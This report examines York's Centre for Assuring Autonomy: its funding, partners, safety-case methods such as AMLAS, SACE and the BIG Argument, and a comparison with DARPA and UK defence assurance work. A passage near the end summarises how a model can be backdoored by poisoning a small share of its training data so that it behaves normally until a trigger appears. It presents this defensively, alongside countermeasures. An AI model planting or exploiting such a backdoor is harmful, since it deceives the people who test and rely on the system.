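The change of name was gradual. York gives January 2024 as the start of the Centre for Assuring Autonomy, but it was still using the Programme's name that April, when it announced a project with NATS, the air traffic control company. The Centre announced its launch on 29 May. John McDermid stayed on as director. Ana MacIntosh, who had come to York in 2018 to set up the Programme, also stayed and now directs the Centre's strategic programmes. The Foundation's grant still runs for a fixed term, although a centre, unlike a programme, normally has no end date.

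### The £10 million and the £13.9 million

The Centre for Assuring Autonomy describes itself as a £10 million partnership between the Foundation and the university, but the Foundation's own records imply that it added about £3.9 million to its original £10 million. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Centre for Assuring Autonomy* values the charity's support at £13.9 million from 2017 to 2028, including the original £10 million. 360Giving's *University of York*, an entry in a public database of grants, lists the two awards separately.

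| | First grant | Second grant |
|---|---|---|
| Date in the database | 12 October 2017 | 5 January 2024 |
| Amount from the Foundation | £10,000,000 | £3,991,201 |
| Years of work | 2018 to 2023 | 2024 to 2028 |
| Average per year | £1.67 million | about £0.8 million |
| Total that York announced | £12 million | £10 million |
| Difference | £2 million, from York | about £6 million, source unclear |

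The accounts support the smaller figure. They record £2,794,000 for the University of York in the year to June 2023 and £1,196,000 in the year to June 2024. Together these are within about £1,000 of the second grant in the database. The accounts don't give the purpose of either sum, but a match this close is unlikely to be a coincidence.

The amounts for the two years split almost exactly 70 to 30. The Foundation records the full value of a grant once it has formally told the recipient of the award, unless it can still withdraw under a break clause. It may therefore have committed the larger part by June 2023 and confirmed the rest the following January. Its accounts for the year to June 2025 list no further award to the university.

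The Foundation is thus giving York about half as much per year as it gave the Programme, before allowing for inflation. The entire second grant is smaller than the £5.5 million that went into the demonstrator projects. The Centre still offers to fund some new research, but it can support outside teams only on a much smaller scale. With less money to attract partners than the Programme had, it more often needs them to bring their own.

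Neither partner appears to have published a breakdown, so it is unclear who provides the other £6 million. York contributed about £2 million to the Programme and would have had to triple that to cover the whole amount, though it could have done so partly in kind, by counting academics' time or space in the new building. The total might also include money from companies or other public grants. The £10 million could also be the size of the first grant, repeated out of habit, but this is less likely because Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Confidence in autonomous systems key to wide-scale adoption in the maritime industry* refers to a "new £10 million" Centre.

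The impact review had described £41.6 million as leveraged funding, but the Foundation wrote in its 2023 accounts that York had "spent £41.6m on creating the Institute for Safe Autonomy". The last announced cost of that building was £45 million, so the sentence may be a drafting mistake. If it is roughly right, almost all the leveraged money went on one building, and the Programme attracted far less for research than the total suggests.

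A later figure has the same problem. In the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Staff Spotlight* interview of May 2025, MacIntosh said that she and her colleagues had secured over £75 million for safe autonomy since 2018. This includes money for the Institute's facilities. If it includes the full £45 million and the Foundation's £14 million, all other funders together provided about £16 million, or a little over £2 million a year. That would be a good result for a university research group, though much less striking than £75 million.

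### Staff, sectors and services

Tim Kelly listed 18 people on the Programme's team in 2018. By May 2025 the Centre had 64: 11 academics, 15 postdoctoral researchers, 33 postgraduate researchers and five operations staff. The postgraduate researchers, who are students, made up just over half of the total.

The Foundation's grant can pay for only some of the others. In April 2026 York advertised a senior research post at the Centre with a salary of £58,225 to £67,468. At that rate, £0.8 million a year would cover about a dozen salaries, with nothing left for pensions, equipment or travel. The university presumably pays most of the academics, and other grants pay many of the researchers.

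The Centre's priority sectors are shipping, health and social care, and cars. It also works in other sectors, and in 2025 it showed regulators how it had assured a robotic arm for dismantling nuclear sites. Health care was the Programme's largest group of demonstrators, so the main change is that shipping is now prominent. This fits the Foundation's strategy for 2024 to 2029, which has safer maritime systems as one of its three priorities.

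McDermid described how the Centre works with different industries in another *Staff Spotlight* (December 2025). The team develops general methods such as AMLAS and SACE, then adapts them with partners who know the industry and its vocabulary. He warned against copying ideas between industries too quickly. Carmakers define an operational design domain, the conditions in which a car may drive itself, but he said engineers can't apply the concept directly at sea. A car can pull over in fog, but a ship in mid-ocean has to cope with whatever weather arrives. He thought that people who operate ships remotely could learn more from air traffic control.

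The Centre held a separate launch in London for the maritime industry. Regulators, insurers, lawyers, ships' pilots and technology companies attended, including several of the groups that McDermid had hoped would read the Body of Knowledge. When the organisers asked what was holding back autonomous ships, attendees mainly named safety assurance, the business case and regulation. McDermid noted that the first two are closely linked. An owner who can't show that a crewless ship is safe has little reason to buy one, however much it might save on wages. People at the launch of a safety centre were likely to name safety as a barrier. They also said that education and training would do most to help the industry adopt the technology.

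Training is one of the Centre's main services. It publishes its guidance free online and also teaches it through professional development courses.

The Centre also advises on request. The International Maritime Organization was drafting a code for autonomous ships and planned to adopt a voluntary version in 2024. People across the industry doubted that the draft was ready, so the Foundation commissioned a rapid independent assessment from the Centre's experts. According to the Foundation, their findings helped show that the code needed more work before governments could decide on it.

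This was useful work on an important document, and it depended on money available at short notice. But it raises the Foundation's potential conflict of interest again, because the company it owns would have to apply the code. There is no sign that this influenced the findings. A stricter code might bring the company more inspection work, but a delay would postpone that work, so it isn't clear which outcome would benefit the company more. The Centre's advice would still be more convincing if someone without a stake in ship inspection had commissioned it.

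### Other funders

The largest addition is SAINTS, a doctoral training centre that UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the government's main research funding body, agreed to fund in autumn 2023. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Doctoral Training Centre for next generation of Safe AI experts* reports that UKRI divided £117 million between 12 such centres for AI. It doesn't give York's exact share, but an equal split would be £9.75 million, more than twice the Foundation's second grant.

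Ibrahim Habli, the research director, also leads SAINTS, which took its first students in the academic year 2024/25. They study "lifelong" safety assurance, which means keeping a system safe as it and its surroundings change. Shakir Laher's team at NHS Digital had found that AMLAS covered this in too little depth. SAINTS brings together computer science, safety engineering, philosophy, law and social science, and students can spend time with regulators or policymakers. It may do more than the original fellowships to build links with regulators, because a PhD student has three or four years to learn how a regulator works, while a fellow had one month at York.

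The Foundation lists SAINTS among the funding York won "as part of the new centre", along with a gift from the Jacobs Foundation. But UKRI announced the SAINTS award before the Centre existed, so the Programme deserves the credit. The Foundation's money probably helped York win the award, because it had paid for the methods and much of the experience York based its bid on.

Two government-backed projects followed in 2025. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious research for the UK government, is paying York to study how frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, could be used safely in fully self-driving cars. Longterm Wiki's *ARIA TA3*, a database entry that draws on York's announcement, puts the grant at £460,000 and names Simon Burton and Radu Calinescu among the leaders. In *2025 news* (2025), the Centre for Assuring Autonomy announced its support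 for CERSI-AI, a new centre of excellence meant to help regulators deal with AI and digital technology in health care.

Companies have joined too. In 2025 the Centre began a partnership on autonomous ships with DNV, a Norwegian company that inspects and classifies ships and so competes directly with Lloyd's Register. DNV's *New partnership significant step towards safety assurance in Maritime Autonomy* says the project will support two PhD students in SAINTS. McDermid also names the carmaker JLR as a partner.

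The most recent partner is Keysight, an American company that makes electronic test equipment and software. It announced a research collaboration with the Centre in September 2026 (*Keysight Collaborates with the Centre for Assuring Autonomy*, Design & Reuse). The two will develop ways to test AI in vehicles and produce evidence for safety cases, in line with ISO PAS 8800, the standard on AI in road vehicles. Keysight expects the results to inform its product AI Software Integrity Builder. The announcement doesn't include the cost of the work or the source of its funding.

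Part of the plan is to explore "measurable safety-scoring". Engineers would welcome a simple number, but the pedestrian detector's accuracy score could not have revealed the gaps in its training data. A safety score could still be useful if it measured how complete the evidence was and engineers could see which parts were missing. A high score would do harm if a carmaker treated it as a substitute for the safety argument.

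Burton's position also needs some care, because he convenes the working group behind ISO PAS 8800 and is now helping Keysight, whose product supports compliance with it. Keysight's choice of Burton makes sense, since few people know the standard better, and standards bodies depend on experts who also work with industry. But other toolmakers could reasonably ask for the same access to his knowledge. Publishing the methods in full would largely give them that.

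### Whether several funders make the Centre freer

A research group with one main funder risks having to follow that funder's interests or close. The Programme was in roughly this position, and according to the University of York's *Funders and collaborators*, its Governing Council included Tony Boylen, principal specialist in the assurance of autonomy at Lloyd's Register, the company that the Foundation owns. His expertise was relevant, and he was one of several members under a chairman from a German research institute. Even so, the Centre is in a stronger position now that it has public money and a partner, DNV, that competes with Lloyd's Register. DNV would have little reason to support research that favoured its rival.

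MacIntosh said in 2025 that the Centre was able to be selective about its partners. They need to be committed to safety, but not experts in it. The Centre could hardly insist on that commitment if it urgently needed every contract.

However, the new funders mostly pay for particular work. ARIA wants research on frontier AI in cars, DNV on ships, and Keysight on methods that could improve its product. Each project may be worthwhile, and York's researchers may have proposed much of the content themselves, but they can't move the money to a more important problem if they find one. MacIntosh called the Foundation's flexible grant a "game-changer" because it lets the team take up opportunities at short notice. The Centre published the interview and has reason to please its main funder, but her explanation is convincing. She also said that no two of the team's investments had been the same, so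 each new source probably brings its own conditions and reporting requirements.

The Centre's freedom therefore depends more on how much of its money is flexible than on how many funders it has. The Foundation's annual contribution has fallen by about half while the team has grown, so the flexible share has almost certainly shrunk. The Centre is now safer from pressure by any one funder, but probably has less room to follow its own priorities.

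The effect may be greatest in industries without wealthy sponsors. Shipping companies and carmakers can pay for research on their own problems, but care homes can't. MacIntosh said she would love to find another charity to help the Centre's work have an impact in health care, cars or energy. Social care might need such a partner even more.

### The BIG Argument

In 2025 the Centre published the BIG Argument, a general structure for AI safety cases. According to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World-first comprehensive safety argument to assure AI*, BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. "Balanced" means that engineers consider safety alongside other ethical concerns, such as privacy and fairness. "Integrated" means that a single argument covers the technical and social parts, so a reader can trace how each supports the whole. "Grounded" means that the argument follows established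 safety practice, including attention to where people will use the system and how much harm it could do.

The BIG Argument builds on York's earlier methods. An AMLAS case for a component fits inside a SACE case for the whole system, but neither shows whether anyone should accept the remaining risk, or whether the people who benefit from the system are the ones it endangers. A self-driving taxi service, for example, might reduce deaths overall while increasing the danger to cyclists. Even with excellent technical evidence, a city would still have to decide whether that trade-off was fair. The BIG Argument includes such questions in the safety case, which begins to fill the gap the Body of Knowledge left on risk acceptance.

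It also extends York's work to general-purpose AI, which is harder to fit into the older methods. Suppose a hospital wants to use a large language model to summarise patients' notes for doctors. AMLAS is meant for engineers who train a model for one particular role, but the hospital is buying a finished model that its developer trained for thousands of uses. The hospital can't choose the training data and probably can't inspect it, so it can't show that the data suit the task.

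The safety case then has to rely more on evidence about the hospital. Staff could test summaries of their own patients' notes and look for missing allergies or wrong doses. They could restrict the model to low-risk tasks, keep the original notes one click away and record errors that doctors find. They would also need to check whether doctors on a busy shift read the original notes, because the safety case shouldn't give much weight to a safeguard that nobody uses. A whole-system approach suits general-purpose models because the hospital can control how people use the model, though not how the developer built it.

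Feakins and colleagues advise starting the safety case at the beginning of design. A hospital that buys a finished model can do this for its own system but not for the model inside it. It needs the developer to supply evidence from training, which a small customer may have no power to demand. A better-structured safety argument makes it easier to see what evidence is missing but can't provide it.

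The Foundation calls the BIG Argument "world-first" and "comprehensive". Other groups had already written about safety cases for AI, so whether it is the first depends on what counts as comprehensive. A fairer test will be whether engineers who did not help write it can use it to build a safety case for a real product, and whether a regulator finds that case easier to judge. ARIA's project on self-driving cars could be an early trial, because it combines a general-purpose model with an industry that York knows well.

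The Centre's leaders have kept some distance from the wider debate about frontier AI. MacIntosh said that public discussion had often centred on existential risks, while York "stayed true" to more immediate and likely harms from autonomous systems. The Centre has still taken part in that debate through McDermid, who was a senior adviser on the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, which informed the international summit in Seoul in May 2024. He advised again for the 2025 summit in France. The Foundation credits him with helping to shape the Seoul summit. He was one of many advisers, so his individual influence is hard to judge, but he brought established safety engineering expertise to a field where many developers have little training in it.

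### Late 2026 and after 2028

The Centre is approaching the end of its third year. It issued a revised version of SACE in July 2026, and two of its researchers attended the congress of the International Maritime Pilots' Association in Bali in August. Its position after 2028 is uncertain because the Foundation's published commitment ends that year and neither partner seems to have announced a further grant.

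Some of the work will probably continue in any case. Students who begin a PhD in autumn 2026 will normally need until 2029 or 2030 to finish. The University of York's *Safe Autonomous Systems* (2026), the advertisement for the senior research post, offers a contract of up to 36 months. Someone who started that autumn could stay until late 2029, so the university must either have other money for the post or expect to find it. Because the advertisement says "up to", the university could offer a shorter contract if it doesn't find the money.

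McDermid sees finding large strategic grants, like those from the Foundation, as one of his main tasks. Competition for the Foundation's money is strong. The Foundation has committed £15 million over ten years to a Global Safety Evidence Centre, which it runs itself. In its 2024/25 financial year, it also announced a £15 million open call for programmes that tackle global safety problems. York could benefit if the Foundation holds similar calls, but it would have to compete with applicants from around the world.

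The Foundation's 2017 awards also funded Discovering Safety, another large programme, at the Health and Safety Executive. An evaluation in 2023/24 found that the programme had been very successful as an exploratory project, but that it was less clear whether its prototypes would bring major benefits to society. The evaluators advised it to concentrate on technologies that businesses could demonstrably use, because its long-term future would depend on them. If the Foundation judges York in the same way, finished safety cases for real ships, cars and hospital systems will help the Centre more than another method would.

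## Comparison with defence-funded programmes

In 2017, while York was setting up the Programme, the US Department of Defense was planning a larger one on much the same problem. Its research agency, DARPA, announced Assured Autonomy that August, ten months after the Foundation's review called the assurance of robots a "white space".

American defence officials had noticed the gap before the Foundation did. *Assured Autonomy* (Neema, 2017), a briefing for possible bidders, quoted a Pentagon strategy from May 2015 which warned that existing test methods were "by themselves, insufficient" for autonomous systems. The subject therefore did not need a charity to take it up, but charity money may have let York do things that defence money would not have allowed. To help test this, this section compares the York programme with DARPA's programme, an Australian defence centre that worked with York,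 and York's own earlier work for defence.

### DARPA's Assured Autonomy

| | The Programme | Assured Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | January 2018 to December 2023 | May 2018 to April 2022, as planned |
| Money | £12 million over six years | $32.7 million budgeted for the first two years |
| Participants | A university team, visiting fellows and 26 demonstrator projects | Research teams from universities and companies, with test vehicles from defence firms |
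| Test cases | Health care, cars, factories, shipping, space and others | Air, land and underwater vehicles |
| Main public outputs | Written guidance and methods | Software tools and research papers |

DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2018) lists $14.7 million for the 2018 financial year and a planned $18 million for 2019. Together, these come to about £25 million at 2018 exchange rates, twice the Programme's total for all six years. The competition was open to all bidders and lasted two months, according to HigherGov's record of the call, *Assured Autonomy* (2017).

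DARPA wanted "continual assurance", in which engineers would build a provisional safety case while designing a machine, and software would keep checking and updating the case while the machine operated. The method depended on what Neema, the programme manager, called "conditional evidence".

Suppose tests show that a crewless ship's cameras recognise other vessels in clear weather. The result supports the safety case only in clear weather, so engineers record that condition and add a monitor to check it at sea. In fog, the monitor detects that the images no longer resemble the training data. The software then gives less weight to that part of the safety case, and a separate guard can restrict what the ship does.

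In 2017, York researchers had proposed a "dynamic" assurance case similar to DARPA's. York went on to write methods for engineers to follow, while DARPA paid for software to automate part of the work.

DARPA divided the work into four areas. Teams in three of them built tools for design and testing, for monitoring, and for updating the safety case. Teams in the fourth supplied the vehicles and set the problems, and Neema barred them from the other three so that no company could set problems that suited its own tools. York, by contrast, ran the demonstrator calls and also worked on some of the winning projects.

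Neema's example of a test problem also involved a crewless ship. The ship first had to avoid collisions under the international rules that all ships follow, a task that would interest any shipping company. It later had to trail another vessel that was trying to get away, which is plainly a military task.

He also gave bidders illustrative numerical targets. At the time, engineers might need 10,000 to 100,000 physical trials to assure a system. DARPA hoped to reduce this to between 10 and 100 by the last phase. The monitors were to use less than 10% of the resources the machine normally used. These targets are a stricter test than York's counts of downloads and leveraged money, because a programme can clearly miss them.

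After the first 18 months, DARPA (2020) reported "early signs of progress" on its air, land and underwater vehicles, a much vaguer measure than the targets. But the programme did leave public results. DARPA planned to make the tools widely available for commercial and defence use, according to its summary, *Assured Autonomy*. A website for them was running by August 2021, when Barve (2021) posted Neema's original briefing there in *Assured Autonomy Tools Portal*.

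### Trusted Autonomous Systems in Australia

Trusted Autonomous Systems was Australia's first Defence Cooperative Research Centre. It developed robotic technology and ran two "common good activities", one on ethics and law and one on assurance. Rachel Horne, who led the assurance work, describes the link with the University of York in the university's *Global collaboration to share expertise*. She and her colleagues tried to find out why autonomous machines were hard to use at sea, in the air and on land, then set up projects to remove the obstacles.

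The York team gave three public webinars for the Australian centre, on AMLAS and on the ethics of assuring AI. At least one took place in 2021, according to the university's list of that year's events. In another, Zoë Porter of York discussed harms that safety engineers usually leave out. Most safety analysis concerns physical injury, according to the University of York's *A principled ethical assurance argument for the use of AI*, but a machine that deals with people in many parts of their lives can harm them in other ways. York later included such questions in the BIG Argument, its general structure for AI safety cases, so a defence body had hosted an early presentation of some of the Programme's least technical work.

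Horne visited York in 2022. She said her centre had no projects on how to carry out assurance, and certainly none as detailed as York's. Its guidance was more general, so it did not overlap with York's. She called the partnership "a no brainer", especially because York was "also funded for the public good".

The word "also" matters because Horne saw her own defence-funded work as serving the public too. Her account still supports giving the Foundation some credit, because an open and well-connected defence centre had not produced detailed assurance methods and turned to a charity-funded team that had. But the Australians may have left this work alone because York was already doing it, in which case the gap reflects a sensible division of labour more than a limitation of defence funding.

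### York's earlier defence work

York was already doing safety engineering and publishing the results before it worked with the Foundation. According to the university, John McDermid, the Programme's director, had earlier helped to develop two British defence safety standards and one for air traffic management. The defence standards are evidently 00-55 and 00-56, though the university prints the numbers slightly differently.

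Later editions of standards 00-055 and 00-056 are still in force. *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (Joint Service Publication 936, 2024), the UK Ministry of Defence's rules on AI, makes 00-055 the main standard for software and 00-056 relevant to many of the larger systems that contain it. McDermid's contribution came well before the charity's grant and has outlasted many research projects, although others have since revised both standards.

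He had also advised the Ministry and Rolls-Royce, which makes military as well as civil engines. The university's accounts of this period identify clients and standards but not the value of the contracts or how much the clients let York publish. York's defence income therefore cannot be compared with the Foundation's £10 million.

York's history suggests that defence work would not have cut the university off from civil industry. The same group there helped to write rules for both weapons and air traffic, and its notation for safety cases spread to both fields. The Foundation chose York partly for experience that defence clients had helped to fund.

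### Freedom to publish

The Foundation's terms favoured public results, and York put its guidance online for nothing. Defence terms would probably have allowed most of this too.

In a 2016 funding announcement, DARPA required contractors to get written approval before publishing, unless the work counted as "fundamental research". DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme was funded from the applied research budget, and the Pentagon generally treats applied research on a university campus as fundamental. Academics in the programme could therefore usually publish freely, while companies might need approval.

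Vardhan, who worked on Assured Autonomy at Vanderbilt University, lists two papers written with Janos Sztipanovits. One is about finding rare failures in controllers that learn. The other is about how a machine can recognise inputs unlike its training data, a problem that York's survey of machine learning had also raised.

Dstl, Britain's defence laboratory, published *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a short introduction for general readers, under a government licence that lets anyone adapt it, even for profit, whereas York's licence for SACE forbids people to distribute altered versions. York has been more open with AMLAS, since Paterson and colleagues published their 2025 article on it under a licence that also allows adaptation.

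Charitable funding makes more difference when research concerns the faults of a particular machine. York and Bosch could publish every gap in their pedestrian data because they risked only some embarrassment. If a team found that a military drone's training data contained no vehicles under camouflage nets, engineers would want that finding in the safety case, but it would also be useful to an enemy.

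DARPA required unclassified vehicles and unclassified problems that would "abstract the key difficulties" of real ones. This allowed researchers to publish, but other engineers could learn only from a simplified version of the military problem. The UK Ministry of Defence requires any model trained on classified data to be classified at least as highly as the data. A safety argument that described such a model in detail would probably have to stay secret too.

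Civil companies have secrets too, and York's project teams could keep some details of their products private. A charity can't force a carmaker to publish its failures. But a company usually loses less than an army does by revealing a fault it has already fixed, so York could expect to publish more real examples than a team working on weapons.

### Work across sectors

DARPA also wanted results that would apply to more than one kind of machine. Neema planned to use at least two vehicles to show that the tools did not depend on a single domain, and the agency expected the tools to work on other systems. The Foundation similarly required York's project teams to produce lessons that other industries could use.

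DARPA gave funding priority to problems with military vehicles, while Lloyd's Register Foundation describes the Programme's projects as ranging across shipping, space and health care.

DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme would probably not have paid for the health-care projects. Armed forces run hospitals and could use safer drug pumps, but a proposal about care robots would have done badly against one about aircraft. Bidders would have known that DARPA was unlikely to choose such research, even though the terms would not have banned it.

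This is the strongest advantage York could claim for charity money, because without that money there would often have been no project. Although a defence-funded method for checking a neural network might still have helped hospitals later, engineers working only on vehicles would not have learned what NHS Digital's team learned from makers of medical software.

The comparison with DARPA shows that York would have needed a different funder for much of its most distinctive work. That funder need not have been a charity, because other civil money, including government grants, could have paid for hospital research.

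The York programme's breadth also had a drawback. Its project teams worked on machines that had little in common, so they could compare only general lessons. DARPA's teams tested their tools on a few shared vehicles, which made it easier to compare the tools and build on each other's work.

### Access to civil regulators

A hospital regulator might doubt advice from a team that also worked for an arms buyer, and some health workers would object on principle. The Programme's civil funding avoided both problems and paid for York staff's time with NHS Digital and the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency.

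However, defence money does not appear to prevent this kind of access. McDermid helped with an air traffic standard before the Programme existed. In Australia, Horne's centre, whose main purpose was defence, produced guidance for civil maritime use. Horne was Director of Autonomy Accreditation by the time she spoke at a Frazer-Nash Consultancy webinar on the value and safety of autonomous systems in the maritime industry.

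The Australian navy had its own reasons to support this work, because a crewless naval vessel has to share the sea with fishing boats and ferries, and a clear route to approval for civil vessels also helps the companies that might build naval ones. A defence funder would have had little reason to pay York to help write rules for an AI tool that reads mammograms.

Neither programme shows that better access led to better regulation. York brought regulators into several projects, but none of its 19 original fellows seems to have worked for a regulator. The Australian centre made regulation part of a senior employee's job, which may have been at least as effective as a charity's good reputation.

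### Open international membership

The Programme took fellows from a wide range of countries. The University of York lists a doctoral student at the University of Tehran, an academic from Brasilia and a company lawyer in the United Arab Emirates.

The terms of defence funding would almost certainly have excluded the fellow from Tehran. The United States has broad sanctions on Iran, and the UK restricts the transfer of military technology to it. A defence ministry would also have been reluctant to pay for a student from an Iranian university to work with people studying how autonomous vehicles fail, even if every paper was public.

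The cases of the other two fellows are less clear. DARPA does not generally limit its funding to Americans. Tel Aviv University's research office circulated a later DARPA call for research on trustworthy AI, which suggests it thought its academics could apply. Israel is a close American ally, but Brazil and the Emirates also have defence ties with the United States, and neither a survey of software methods nor an essay on civil liability has obvious military value. Security checks might have delayed the two fellows without excluding them.

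British export controls and rules on foreign researchers can apply to a university whoever pays for the research, which limits the advantage of a charity's money. York could not have shared controlled military technology with a fellow just because the Foundation had no objection. The Foundation's money allowed an open scheme, but only on a subject that was already open.

It is also hard to say how much the wider membership improved York's methods. The lawyer's four posts on liability in the Emirates are a clear result that a defence agency would probably not have requested. York lists no papers for the fellows from Tehran and Brasilia, though they may have contributed in other ways or taken useful ideas home.

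### What defence funders could offer

York's project teams often had to test machines in whatever space was available. The TIGARS team's laboratory was so small that it caused some of the golf cart's errors. DARPA's teams had better equipment. Inside Defense, a trade news service, reported that DARPA's teams would be able to test algorithms on Boeing's systems, including a modified Cessna, and that Northrop Grumman would also supply testbeds.

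ANSR, a later DARPA programme on trustworthy AI, begins in computer games and is due to end with a fully autonomous reconnaissance mission in a live exercise at military sites, according to Intelligence Community News' *DARPA launches ANSR program*. The Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University tests what the other teams produce. A £200,000 demonstrator project could not pay for anything similar, and few civil organisations have large areas of land or airspace where a machine can fail without endangering the public.

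Defence ministries can also require suppliers to use a method, because they buy the systems. NHS Digital could only advise manufacturers to follow AMLAS. Under JSP 936, officials who buy AI must require suppliers to show that they are competent to deliver it. If the AI affects safety, suppliers must also provide evidence to support the safety argument. A company that refuses can lose the contract, which gives it a stronger reason to write a good safety case than free guidance does.

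This power has limits. The Ministry describes many of its rules as an "aiming point", because the tools to support them are still in development. Teams that can't comply may adapt the rules if they assess and manage the extra risk. DARPA pays for research but does not usually buy the finished equipment, so its teams still had to persuade another part of the Pentagon to use their tools. One possible user, the Pentagon's office for operational testing (DOT&E), was certainly aware of them, as it included the programme in a list of projects, *Assured Autonomy* (2022), soon after the programme's planned end.

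Defence funders also had more to offer on adversaries. Most safety engineering deals with accidents, but an adversary looks for inputs that engineers overlooked. Dstl's guide explains, for instance, how someone can leave a "backdoor" in a model by changing a small part of its training data. The model then behaves normally until it receives a particular signal, which ordinary tests are unlikely to include. Dstl recommends using data only from trustworthy sources and paying teams to try to break the system.

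If a driverless supply truck always gives way, an enemy can stop it by repeatedly walking in front of it. A civil designer might accept some unnecessary stops for the sake of safety, but soldiers may depend on the truck's arrival. The UK Ministry of Defence asks teams to consider whether a system should "fail safe", for example by stopping, or keep working after a fault.

York's programme did take attackers into account. Ashmore and colleagues treated hostile inputs as a separate set that developers must consider, and the TIGARS team wrote about cybersecurity. It is unclear how far DARPA addressed attacks. In 2017 Neema said the aim was to guarantee safety in "adversarial environments", but the agency's February 2018 budget used the word "uncertain" instead, which could simply refer to conditions such as bad weather.

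York's methods hardly address the use of force. The Body of Knowledge defines an accident as an unintended event that leads to harm. This works for a hospital robot, which should never injure anyone. A missile is supposed to cause harm, so engineers have to argue that it will harm only what its operators lawfully chose to attack. That argument depends on the law of war and on who gives the order.

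The Ministry has had to write rules for this. Its teams must identify everyone an AI system may affect, including the targets of military action, and must show that a person remains responsible for what the system does. Weapons get special attention. Projects with critical ethical risk need approval from one of the department's most senior civil servants or, in exceptional cases, from ministers. A civil programme had good reasons not to address these issues, but assuring an autonomous weapon will require more than AMLAS and SACE.

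### The Foundation's interest in assurance

Military funders have an obvious interest in the results of their research because they want to use the machines. The Foundation also has an interest, though a less obvious one, because it owns Lloyd's Register, which sells inspection and advice. The Programme's team nevertheless called itself a provider of "independent, practical guidance" in the University of York's *AAIP annual review 2021* (2022).

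There is little sign that York favours Lloyd's Register over its competitors. York's methods are free and don't require anyone to hire a particular inspector, and DNV, a direct competitor of Lloyd's Register, has chosen to work with the Centre. Lloyd's Register could have learned of York's work early through its specialist on the Governing Council and its employee's fellowship, but publication would soon have removed most of that advantage.

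DNV's involvement leaves a broader concern, because DNV and Lloyd's Register both sell assurance and both gain if shipowners and regulators decide that autonomous ships need more of it. A method that requires a long safety case with evidence at every stage creates work for the whole assurance industry. York also has an interest, because it teaches courses on its methods. None of these organisations would gain much from research showing that a cheaper check was just as good.

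York can reply that its researchers supported safety cases for decades before the Foundation paid them, including when they worked for the Ministry of Defence. A military buyer has to pay for assurance and would like to pay less, yet it accepted the same basic approach. The Foundation therefore did not buy York's opinion, but it did choose a group whose existing opinion was compatible with its company's business, which is still a form of influence, though a weaker one. However, the Foundation's earlier call for work on self-certification suggests that its company's sales were not its only concern.

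A defence ministry would not clearly be a more impartial funder than the Foundation, because it buys and operates the machines, writes many of the safety rules and is sometimes under strong pressure to put equipment into use quickly. Researchers might find it awkward to tell a ministry that a weapon it had already bought could not be assured. The Foundation is under no such pressure over a particular machine, and it can't withhold a York paper on grounds of national security.

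"Independent" is fair if it means that York's academics decide what to write, but too strong if it suggests that nobody involved stands to gain. York could deal with much of the problem by stating that the Foundation owns Lloyd's Register wherever it gives advice on shipping rules. It could also study whether its methods prevent enough mistakes to justify their cost, preferably with evaluators from outside the assurance industry.

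### York's work in British defence

York's ideas have returned to defence, regardless of who funded them. The clearest route was the survey of machine learning that Rob Ashmore of Dstl wrote with two York researchers during his fellowship.

Dstl's 2021 guide has seven references, and the survey is the only technical paper on assurance among them. Both works divide a model's inputs into the same four sets, which Dstl presents in a few short paragraphs for readers who would not read a long academic survey.

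AMLAS is not among the references, although York had published it earlier that year. A Dstl scientist has said that it had "some influence" on the guide. This modest influence is believable but hard to separate from that of the survey, since AMLAS uses the survey's four stages. York has also taught courses for Dstl, which would have spread York's methods among staff without leaving a trace in published documents.

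The Ministry later used the survey in its own rules. In JSP 936 it asks for training data that are relevant, complete, balanced and accurate, and credits Ashmore and his co-authors with these properties in a footnote. The Ministry adds details that suit its equipment. For example, to count as accurate, data should come from sensors like those on the finished machine, so images from a good commercial camera might not be suitable for training a drone with a cheaper one.

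In these rules, the Ministry uses "must" for compulsory requirements and "should" for recommended good practice. The four properties come under "should", so a project team has to consider them but can depart from them. The team must, however, keep separate data for training, testing and final verification. York's researchers helped to shape the Ministry's advice on data more than its compulsory rules.

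The text of JSP 936 does not mention York, AMLAS or SACE. Some of its requirements resemble York's methods. Teams must look for hazards that the AI creates, pass them to the engineers responsible for the whole system, and check that the machine behaves safely outside its intended conditions. But these ideas are common in safety engineering, and the Ministry could have taken them from its own standards, so the resemblance is weak evidence that it used AMLAS or SACE.

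The rules have a second part with more detailed advice, which the public can't read, according to *Supporting Resources*, a page on a military ethics website that accompanies a tool made with Dstl. That part may recommend York's methods or not mention them. The secrecy is a small example of the problem with defence publication, because the public can check how NHS Digital adapted AMLAS for hospitals but not whether the Ministry has done the same for weapons.

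The Ministry also tells its teams to adopt civil standards where they can and to add military requirements only where they need them, a difference it calls the "military delta". A team buying a driverless truck could therefore use AMLAS for the ordinary parts of the safety case, then do extra work on ambushes, jammed signals and damaged roads. Free civil methods save the Ministry money, though it must still pay for the extra work itself.

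Ideas moved in both directions between the charity-funded programme and defence. Dstl presumably kept paying Ashmore's salary while he worked on the survey, and the Foundation's grant supported his York colleagues and probably his travel. The Ministry then drew on work that one of its own scientists had helped to write. The Foundation mainly contributed a civil setting in which a defence scientist and two academics could write and publish for hospitals, carmakers and armed forces at once.
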